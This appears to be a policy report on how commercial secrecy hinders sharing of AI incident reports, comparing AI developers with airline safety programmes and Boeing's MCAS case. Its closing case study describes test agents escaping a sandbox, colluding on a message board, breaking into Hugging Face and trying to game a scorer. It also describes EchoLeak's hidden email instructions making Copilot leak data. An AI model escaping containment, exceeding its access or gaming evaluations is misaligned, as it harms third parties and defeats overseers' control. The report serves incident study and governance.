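# Commercial secrecy and capability disclosure as barriers to sharing AI incident reports

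## What an AI incident report is, and who might receive it

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, or behaved in a way that its developer did not intend and that matters for safety. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for gathering such reports so that organisations can learn from each other's failures. Similar systems for AI are only beginning to appear. Developers have business reasons to keep competitors from learning the details that would help them prevent a similar failure, including how the developer trained the model, which safeguard failed and what the model turned out to be able to do. A thorough incident report can hardly avoid some capability disclosure, which means revealing what a model can do, either deliberately or by implication.

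The companies concerned are frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the model is released to customers. Developers also have internal models, which they use or test but have not released, and these fail too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An unreleased OpenAI model took part when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, with tools such as a browser) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI could redact any non-public information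 from the investigators' account.

### What counts as an incident

Official definitions are mostly narrower than the one above. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets many of the common terms in this field, limits AI incidents to events that cause actual harm. Under its framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such a result is an AI hazard. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are therefore hazards.

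*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions now in use and found that they differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The European Union's AI Act limits "serious incident" to cases where harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news stories and submissions, also includes "near harm" events. Three of California's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require that harm has occurred. The fourth, which does not, covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has since adopted the same definition.

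Legal definitions of an incident can leave out near misses. Suppose a model tries to disable a monitoring tool during internal use, an engineer notices within the hour, and nobody is harmed. A safety team at another company would probably like to know. The event is not a serious incident in Europe, and whether California's definition covers it depends on whether the model used deception and how much the risk rose. Sidhu and colleagues note that industries with a long safety record collect near misses as part of their detection systems, but nothing comparable is in wide use for AI. Whether outsiders hear of a near miss therefore depends largely on the developer's willingness to tell them, and commercial motives can influence that decision most when the law doesn't require disclosure.

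### What a full report contains

A full report covers what happened, which model was involved, how the incident was discovered, why it happened and what the developer did to fix it. Official forms differ greatly in how much of this information they require.

California asks for the shortest report, which covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires much more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign the code must give the authorities a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis.

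The OECD's form has 29 fields, of which only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The optional fields include the system's name and version, any link to the training data, the actions taken afterwards and the steps for reproducing the failure. A submitter could therefore complete the mandatory part without naming the model, and leave out nearly everything that an engineer elsewhere would need. The OECD made these fields optional because it wants anyone to be able to file a report, including people with no inside knowledge. As a result, two documents called incident reports can differ enormously in how much they disclose.

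An easily overlooked part of an incident report is how the developer found out about the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. This part of the report shows whether the developer's monitoring worked, which is useful to others who run similar monitors but embarrassing for the developer if the monitoring failed.

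The cause is the hardest part to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces an agent's failure through a chain of causes. Some are in the system: the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions to the model, or the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Others are in the context, such as an ambiguous task or a web page containing hostile text. The causes closest to the incident are what the paper calls cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks an input, misreads it, chooses badly or carries out its choice incorrectly. For example, an agent might read hidden instructions on a web page and send a user's private data to a stranger. Weak input filtering is a system cause, the hostile page is part of the context, and misreading the page's text as a command from the user is a cognitive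 error.

To tell which of these mattered, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, including its written reasoning, along with records of how the developer built and changed the system and details of the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues propose putting only some of this in the report, which would include redacted logs, the exact model version and the less sensitive settings of the run. The developer would keep the complete logs, the training details and the record of changes, and show them to investigators on request.

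METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outsiders to see much of the detail in an incident report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR would ask, including which safeguards were active, whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), and whether the planned fix would address the root cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

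EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public advisories what happened, but not how Copilot's defences worked or why the model complied. Another company with an assistant that reads email could learn from the advisories that it might be at risk, but not much about what to change.

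### Three audiences

A report can go to a government body, to competing developers or to the public, and the company runs a different risk with each.

A company that reports an incident to a government body may face a fine, an order to withdraw a model or a lawsuit, and it has to trust officials to keep the report secure. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list information security first among the things a government recipient needs, before technical competence. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency runs each one. A company has less to fear from an agency that cannot penalise it, though the report could still leak.

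Competitors cannot fine a company that reports an incident, but they may gain competitive intelligence from the report, meaning information that helps a rival build, price, time or attack a product. They are also among the readers best able to use the safety lesson, the part of the report that helps others prevent a similar failure, because they train similar models and face similar problems.

The obvious risk of publishing an incident report is damage to the company's reputation, especially among customers and investors. Regulators, rivals, lawyers and attackers also read what a company publishes, and the company cannot take it back. A developer that would tell a regulator or a rival in confidence may therefore still refuse to publish.

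Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose sorting the information by audience. Only governments would see how a developer builds and deploys its models. Accounts of incidents, near misses and safety measures would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute reports of their own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

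This would protect much of what a company cares about. But Ezell and colleagues include training data and learning methods among the system factors that produce failures, so when the fault lies in training, a report without them omits the cause. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap. They give the example of alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended, which are both a safety measure and part of what makes the model capable.

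### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is usually voluntary and doesn't require an incident to prompt it. Incident reporting, in the Forum's sense, is a formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It goes only from company to authority, and the law usually requires it. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mainly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

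Under these definitions, a developer that sends a competitor an account of a failure is sharing information, even if it filed an identical document with a regulator. A company's public account of its own failure does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they say in exchanges with each other if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. It also wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly, so that serious cases are not lost among trivial ones, and to leave near misses mostly to voluntary sharing. Sidhu and colleagues cite opposing views. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, and others point out that harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in aggregate.

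The Forum's view should be discounted somewhat because its members would carry the burden of a broad reporting duty, but its point about noise is fair. The proposal's weakness is that it leaves near misses to voluntary sharing, and the Forum itself writes that the value of such sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear a penalty, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. Near misses would therefore be reported through the channel that companies are most likely to stop using when they fear commercial harm.

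### Three motives for silence

That warning combines several fears that discussions of AI incidents often treat as a single reluctance to talk. Separating them is useful because they have different remedies.

A company may fear legal liability, because a regulator or an injured customer may use its report as evidence that something went wrong. The European Commission has tried to calm this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A stronger remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects defined conduct from legal liability. Kolt and colleagues suggest one for companies that take part in reporting.

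A company may also fear that a report will help attackers. If it explains how someone got past a safeguard, others can try the same method on its model or a competitor's. Delaying disclosure often helps, because the method is much less dangerous once developers have fixed the weakness.

A safe harbour does not protect a company's commercial advantage, because a rival can still read the report and learn how to train a better model. A training method can stay valuable long after the problem is fixed. Damage to reputation is also a commercial concern, since a company that loses its customers' trust loses business, although this loss does not depend on a rival learning a technical secret.

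A company can have all three motives for leaving out the same detail. An explanation of why Copilot obeyed the hidden email might have helped an attacker, a plaintiff and a competing maker of office assistants. An outsider who sees only that something is missing cannot tell which of them the company had in mind, and a company with a commercial reason can cite security instead. This report is about commercial advantage. It covers liability and the danger from attackers only where they interact with commercial advantage, for instance where a company's protection against lawsuits depends on how widely it has shared an incident report.

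AI developers have a stronger commercial motive for secrecy than airlines, which people often hold up as the model for sharing safety information. Two airlines frequently fly the same aircraft. If a mechanic at one finds a faulty valve, the report directly helps the other and reveals little about either business, because a third company designed the valve. Airlines also have a custom of not advertising themselves as safer than their rivals. A frontier AI developer is in effect both the manufacturer and the operator, so a report about a fault in its model is a report about its own design, and a competitor that reads it may not have the same fault. Some weaknesses are common to different companies' models. For example, any assistant that reads email has to cope with hidden instructions. But a developer deciding whether to send a report cannot be sure in advance that its rivals share the problem,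 while it knows that they will learn something about its own model from the report.

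## How airlines came not to compete on safety

Airlines avoid competing on safety through two habits that developed separately. They keep safety comparisons out of their advertising, and they share safety information. The advertising habit came first, mostly because airlines feared frightening passengers. The sharing came later, through institutions that the US government and the industry built from the 1970s onwards.

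An airline that follows the norm does not claim a better safety record than a rival or criticise a rival's safety. It can still say that flying is safe, and it can hint that its own record is better. The norm is a custom, and breaking it is not necessarily unlawful. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, concluded that an advertisement in which the airline Blue Islands stressed that it flew with two pilots was unlikely to mislead. An explicit agreement among competitors to keep quiet about safety would raise antitrust questions, which a later section covers.

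### An old silence

*Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) recounts that airlines in the 1920s and 1930s had to persuade people to fly at all, and often mentioned safety in their advertisements. Safety was a reasonable concern. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, which would be about 7,000 deaths a year at today's passenger numbers, according to *Why safety isn't safe*, a history of airline advertising by Fly the Branded Skies.

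By 1967 it had become risky for airlines to be candid about safety. Pacific Air Lines tried it that year in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement written by the comedian Stan Freberg. Within days, the airline's vice president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs over the advertisement.

Airline spokesmen explained in The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989) why they avoided talking about safety. They said that reassurance makes passengers wonder why they need it, and that an airline that has boasted about safety looks worse after a crash than one that kept quiet. American Airlines advertised the skill of its pilots and mechanics and left passengers to infer that it was safe. A competitor thought even this was reckless and said American was "riding for a fall".

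Glen Winn, an aviation security expert quoted by Linshi, traces airlines' silence about safety to the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. Pan Am had been advertising itself as the safest and most secure airline. But a spokesman for the US airlines' trade association told The Holmes Report the following year that it was "historically" unusual for an airline to discuss its own safety, so the bombing probably reinforced an existing habit.

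In 1991 Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, complained that airlines competed on ham sandwiches and wine but treated maintenance quality as an impolite subject. He said American had already drawn up storyboards for a commercial to run if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began publishing safety figures for each airline. American never made the commercial, but Kiwi International, a discount carrier, advertised its "perfect safety record" in the mid-1990s. The FAA shut Kiwi down for safety violations a few years later.

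The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, shows why the silence is odd in theory. Suppose two airlines fly the same route. If they offer identical safety and everything else is equal, they can compete only on price, and their profits disappear. If one offers more safety at a higher fare, each attracts a different group of passengers and both make money. Savage writes the probability of a crash as 1 − S and a passenger's aversion to crashing as θ. The passenger picks the safer airline H over the cheaper airline L when

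θ > (p_H − p_L) / (S_H − S_L),

where p is the fare. The model works only if passengers can perceive the difference in S. As the difference they perceive shrinks towards zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, and nobody will pay extra for the safer airline.

Savage argues that passengers mostly cannot perceive how safe an airline is. Crashes are too rare to reveal one airline's underlying risk, and even professionals struggle to infer it from training or maintenance. Safety advertising could also reduce demand for flying as a whole. Savage cites a study of Taiwan that found a crash temporarily cut demand for other airlines by 5 per cent, so an airline that draws attention to a rival's risks may lose customers too.

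The norm is stronger in some countries than in others. Zygomatica's *Is aviation safety shameful thing*, a survey of 83 major airlines' websites, found that only 35 per cent mentioned safety, but up to 65 per cent of airlines in developing countries used it as a selling point. This fits the history, since airlines talk about safety where customers still doubt it.

### Four engines or two

In 1999 Airbus ran an advertisement showing its four-engine A340 over an ocean, with a line about how reassuring it was to have four engines rather than two far from home. Boeing's competing long-haul jet, the 777, had two. Boeing objected that Airbus had breached an unwritten understanding not to market aircraft on safety, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2012) later reported. FlightGlobal's *Continental boss hits out at Airbus A340/ETOPS campaign* reported that Gordon Bethune, Continental's chief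 executive, also attacked the campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Virgin Breaks Taboo and Talks About Safety in Ads* (2001) reported that Airbus's wording angered many in the industry and that the company withdrew the advertisements.

The pressure only partly worked. Airbus kept a milder slogan, "4 engines 4 long haul", and put it on a huge billboard at the 2002 Farnborough Air Show. Virgin Atlantic painted the slogan on its A340s. After the September 2001 attacks, Virgin's chairman, Richard Branson, published an open letter praising the airline's four-engine fleet and its reinforced cockpit doors. The Independent's *Two engines bad?* quoted a holiday brochure that called two engines "a bit stingy", although Virgin maintained that it would never criticise other airlines' safety standards.

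The engineering argument favored twin-engine jets. In *Time to paint over a slogan, VS* (2007), James Wallace, an aerospace reporter in Seattle, writes that engines on long-range twin-engine flights were shutting down less than half as often as in the 1980s. The FAA had required twins to stay within 180 minutes of an airport, or 207 in some cases, and in 2007 it raised the limit to 330. It also required four-engine jets to meet some standards that had applied only to twins, such as carrying equipment that could suppress a cargo fire until the plane reached an airport. In 2005 airlines ordered 154 twin-engine 777s and 15 four-engine A340s.

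Airbus had advertised a design feature that matched passengers' intuitions about safety but turned out to be a poor guide to risk. This supports the norm against competing on safety, because companies that do so before anyone can measure safety well are likely to compete on whatever sounds safe.

### Whether there is a difference to advertise

Airlines' silence about safety would matter more if some airlines were much safer than others. In 1999 Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, argued that differences between airlines' records mostly disappear when the airlines fly the same routes. INFORMS's *Head to Head, No Proof Major Airlines Are Safer* (1999) reports that between 1987 and 1996, the risk of death per flight was about 15 times as high in the developing world as in rich countries on domestic jet routes, and about seven times as high on international jet routes.

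Barnett found that airlines from rich and developing countries were about equally safe on routes between the two groups of countries, such as Paris to Karachi, where both kinds of airline fly. In his slides for NEXTOR (1998), a university research group on aviation, he counted crashes by the share of passengers killed, so a crash that killed half of those on board counted as half. Rich-country airlines had 4.03 of these crash equivalents in about 2.5 million flights, and developing-country airlines had 4.98 in about 3 million, or roughly one per 600,000 flights for each group. The danger seemed to lie in where the planes flew and in what conditions. An update for NEXTOR (2015) found a similar result for 2000 to 2015, with risks of one in 2 million for rich-country airlines and one in 2.5 million for the others.

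Barnett disclosed that a law firm had hired him to defend ValuJet, a new low-cost airline, after its 1996 crash. He concluded that new American carriers were not demonstrably more dangerous than established ones. A later paper, *Airlines as baseball players*, reached the same conclusion for US domestic jets between 1983 and 2002 using a different statistical method. Savage is less sure, citing his earlier finding that the airlines that entered the US market in the early 1990s had worse records than established ones.

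With only four or five crash equivalents on each side, one group of airlines could be twice as dangerous as the other and the data might not show it. Barnett's figures support the claim that passengers have no good statistical reason to choose one airline over another on the same route, but they cannot establish that all airlines are equally careful.

### How the sharing works

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a small mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. Unclear charting and terminology for the approach were among the causes. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. Dennis Murphy, an airline pilot, writes in an essay for Econlib that United's internal safety programme caught the problem and warned United's crews, but that TWA had no access to the warning.

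The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything unsafe. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish anyone. The FAA also generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA's analysts read the full report, sometimes call the person who sent it, and then remove identifying details. Anyone, including a competing airline, can search the resulting database.

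ASRS collects voluntary reports from individuals. Two other programmes run inside each airline. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report problems to a committee with members from the company, the union and the FAA. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the airline downloads data from its aircraft's recorders after routine flights and searches for events such as an approach flown too fast. Only a small group at the airline can connect a flight to its crew, and it usually contacts the pilots through a union representative. The FAA's own regulations bar it from using this data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

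An airline learns only about its own flights from these programmes. To see patterns across the industry, airlines send data to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry set up in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates ASIAS, and its analysts work with the detailed records under agreements that restrict how they can use them. An airline can compare its rate of, say, unstable approaches at a particular airport with the industry average, but it cannot look up a named competitor's rate.

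The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government, industry and labour organisations formed in 1997, decides what to do about the patterns. According to Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the team decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly, which made the old advertising custom an explicit principle. Its members examine the largest risks together and agree on measures that airlines then adopt voluntarily. Millam's *Big Brother vs. Safety* (2016) explains that the FAA reserves its enforcement powers for companies that cannot or will not meet basic standards.

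| Programme | Who submits | Who sees raw data | Details removed | What competitors receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation workers | NASA analysts | Names and identifying details of people and companies | Public database and safety bulletins |
| ASAP | An airline's employees | A committee of airline, union and FAA | The reporter's identity, before wider sharing | Nothing directly |
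| FOQA | The airline, from its aircraft | A small group at the airline | The crew's identity | Nothing directly |
| ASIAS | Airlines, from ASAP and FOQA | MITRE analysts | Crew and airline identity in results | Industry-wide trends and averages |
| CAST | Members, drawing on ASIAS and accident investigations | Mostly works from analyses | Airline identity in pooled data | Agreed safety measures |

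Airlines also talk to each other directly at InfoShare, a meeting the FAA and the industry have held twice a year since 2008. Airlines and labour groups describe high-risk events and what they did about them. Because people from competing companies attend, InfoShare is closer to an exchange of incident reports than anything in the table, and it also depends most on trust.

Federal law protects much of the data that passes through the government. Under 49 U.S.C. 40123, which Congress passed in 1996, the FAA must not disclose safety information that a company provided voluntarily if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage companies from providing such information, which helps it do its work, and that withholding the information is consistent with its safety and security duties. The FAA's regulation 14 CFR Part 193 sets out how the agency designates a programme's information as protected.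 Journalists and competitors cannot obtain protected information through a freedom of information request. The FAA can still release it in some circumstances, for example to correct a dangerous condition or assist a criminal investigation, and can publish summaries with identities removed to explain a new rule.

The statute restricts disclosure by the FAA and by other agencies that receive the data from the FAA. It doesn't give an airline a general right to withhold its own records from a court, so a crash victim's lawyer may still seek them from the airline. The protection is strongest against the risk most relevant to this comparison, that a competitor will obtain a report an airline made to the government.

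### How much safer flying became

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, roughly the first decade of CAST's work. CAST had set a target of 80 per cent and chose its measures by estimating how much each would reduce risk, so its supporters have some basis for giving it credit.

But flying was already getting safer. MIT News reports that the worldwide risk of death has roughly halved every decade since the 1960s, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Most of that period came before ASIAS, and the trend includes many countries with weaker arrangements for sharing. Engines became more reliable, and airlines installed better warnings against flying into terrain. CAST promoted some of this equipment, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the technology. Fatal crashes of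 US airlines are also so rare that one or two can change a decade's figure. US safety improved faster than the long-term trend, and sharing probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much because there is no comparable case without CAST.

### Why the reports are commercially harmless

United's near miss before the TWA crash shows how little commercial information an airline may give away by sharing a safety warning. The lesson was that crews could misread the instructions for an approach to Dulles, where TWA also flew and received the same kind of instructions. The warning would not have helped TWA set fares, choose routes or attract United's customers.

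Airlines fly many of the same aircraft, train crews in similar procedures, and use the same airports and air traffic control. A report of a flight crew's error usually reveals little about proprietary technology. If data from several airlines show that aircraft approach one runway too fast, the cause may be the layout of the airspace, which no airline owns. Analysts can often remove the details that would embarrass a company, such as its name and the date, without making the report useless.

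Airlines' secrets are mostly about costs, pricing and schedules, which a pool of shared safety data doesn't need to include. This separation comes from the nature of the airline business and would exist whether or not airlines wanted to cooperate. Higgins proposes a body like CAST for AI companies, but the comparison with aviation supports this only to the extent that AI companies would have to disclose similar kinds of information.

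### The case against the norm

William Voss, then head of the international nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, criticised an understanding among airlines that they "will not speak ill of another's safety efforts" in *Gentlemen's Agreement* (Voss, 2010). He thought some airlines were clearly safer than others and that it might be time to admit it.

Voss argued that price competition can push airline safety standards down to the legal minimum. Many leading airlines do far more than regulations require, but a competitor that does only the minimum can charge less. If passengers cannot tell the two apart, the careful airline loses business and has to cut back. Regulators cannot easily raise the minimum, because in many countries they have to show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and flying is already so safe that a new rule is unlikely to save a life soon. Voss wanted the industry to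 set higher standards jointly and publicly, and to name the companies that refused to meet them.

Some evidence supports him. Savage describes a study of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 in which a fall in financial performance from average to one standard deviation below average raised the estimated accident rate by 7.5 per cent. The effect appeared only among the small and medium-sized carriers. Savage also explains that an airline could exploit the industry's silence about safety by spending less on maintenance while charging the normal fare, and its record may not become visibly worse for years. He doubts that every airline will do this, because passengers can recognise and avoid a notorious one.

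Barnett's statistics do not refute Voss, because they count deaths, while Voss is concerned with practices that make deaths less likely. An airline can keep reducing its safety margin for a long time before anyone dies.

The problem became public in 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. Colgan was a regional airline flying under the Continental brand. *Code-Sharing Collectivism* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports that at a federal symposium in 2010, the father of one victim asked why major airlines did not require their partners to hire and train pilots to the same level as their own. Safety executives from Delta and US Airways conceded that they had set no firm standard for partners' pilot hiring and qualifications.

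The same symposium showed that airlines do judge one another when their own brands are at stake. They audited their partners beyond what the FAA required, and United suspended its arrangement with Thai Airways over a late safety audit, even though unrest in Bangkok had caused the delay. American Eagle, a regional carrier, had thought it unnecessary to join an international register of audited airlines until news stories raised doubts about regional safety, and this public scrutiny apparently raised its standards.

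Defenders of the norm reply that airlines would share less data if they competed on safety. Fly the Branded Skies makes this argument against Crandall's proposal. It is plausible, because an airline that advertises a low rate of dangerous approaches has a reason to withhold data that would help others lower theirs. But Voss was asking for public standards, and an airline can announce that it passed an audit without publishing its incident reports. Cooperation seems to depend more on keeping those reports confidential than on keeping quiet about which airlines meet a high standard.

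### What Boeing withheld

Like AI developers, aircraft manufacturers have their own designs to protect, which makes them a closer comparison than airlines. The most serious recent case of a manufacturer withholding safety information is the Boeing 737 MAX.

Boeing sold the MAX by promising that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to it after a short computer course, without expensive simulator training. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to discount Southwest Airlines' aircraft by $1 million each if the FAA required simulator training. The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed conditions and later extended it to low speeds, such as just after take-off. MCAS could act on the reading of a single sensor.

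In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about this extension. The group, which set training requirements, therefore left MCAS out of its report on the aircraft, and the manuals and training for US airlines did not mention it either. One of the two pilots was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury later acquitted him.

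In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. Boeing told airlines about MCAS only after that crash. MCAS also contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157. Boeing had also known since 2017 that a warning light meant to show disagreement between two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

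CAST and ASIAS were both operating throughout, but they could not supply the missing fact, because airlines can pool only what they know about their aircraft and the manufacturer had not told them. Pasztor (2004), in *Airbus May Not Have Pressed Plane-Tail Safety Warnings*, reported a similar failure at Airbus, whose engineers had recognised the potential for a catastrophic tail failure years before an American Airlines A300 crashed in 2001 but had not explicitly warned pilots or airlines. That case is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because a company can fail to warn for other reasons.

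Boeing withheld safety information about MCAS from its regulator and customers to protect sales, not to keep Airbus from copying the system. It wanted to avoid a training requirement that would have made the aircraft less attractive to buyers. A frontier developer can have the same motive when an incident threatens a product launch.

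## What an AI incident report reveals to a competitor, and what it teaches

Whether AI developers could share incident reports with as little commercial harm as airlines do depends on how far the useful facts in them can be separated from the commercially valuable ones. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best case for testing this because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all published accounts of it, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage.

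### The order of disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and an internal research model, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and ran the agents in isolated computing environments without direct internet access. The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials exposed online and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

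Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. It lists what the intruder reached and which weaknesses the company had since closed. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer.

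On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It also disclosed the cause, a cyber capability test that had gone wrong, and the involvement of "an even more capable pre-release model" alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face, the victim, followed on 27 July with a technical timeline of the intrusion, and at that point it had published more than OpenAI, the developer. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's inference that the agents had been trying to cheat on their test by finding the solutions. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the timeline extremely detailed and noted that OpenAI had still not explained how its agents got out of the sandbox.

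The independent account came on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The internal model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

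Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to get information about the scoring program, whereas both companies had said the goal was to obtain test answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

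This correction shows that agents that cannot do a task may go to great lengths to get past a check they have only read about. A developer running similar tests who thinks the agents were trying to get the answers will keep answers off the internet, and could miss this problem.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, describing the earlier warnings it had missed and the causes it had found in training.

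### What competitors learned about the unreleased model

Hugging Face's first post contained nothing about the model. Five days later, competitors knew that OpenAI had a model stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, that it could break into real systems, and, from the word "pre-release", that OpenAI might be planning to release it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework.

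On 28 July OpenAI corrected a misleading impression about its launch plans. It wrote that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. To make this correction, OpenAI had to give competitors more information about its product plans.

In August OpenAI added that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Neither fact reveals much alone, but a competitor can combine them. If two models are similar in scale and one is clearly more capable, the competitor can reasonably infer that the difference comes from training, and it already knows two of the things OpenAI trained for.

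The August documents also mentioned Astra, OpenAI's next model. A different internal model from the same family had taken part in break-ins to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that Astra-class models might have critical cyber abilities, that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. This information would be useful to a competitor choosing a launch date.

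OpenAI withheld other details as intellectual property. It redacted some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, and some figures, including the agents' working budgets. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. One agent had named itself, and OpenAI replaced part of the name with "[big]", apparently because the original indicated the size of the agent's budget.

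Readers seem to have lost fairly little to these redactions. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope of the investigation was a bigger limit, because it excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

### What outsiders needed and lacked

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, people across the industry were asking for more details. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of a competitor, Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). He asked whether a top-level agent had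 known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted away from its values.

Schulman's question is a good safety question. Thinking Machines would also learn something from the answer about how OpenAI divides work among agents and how well the arrangement works. Nothing suggests that Schulman asked for that reason, but OpenAI could not answer him without disclosing this information.

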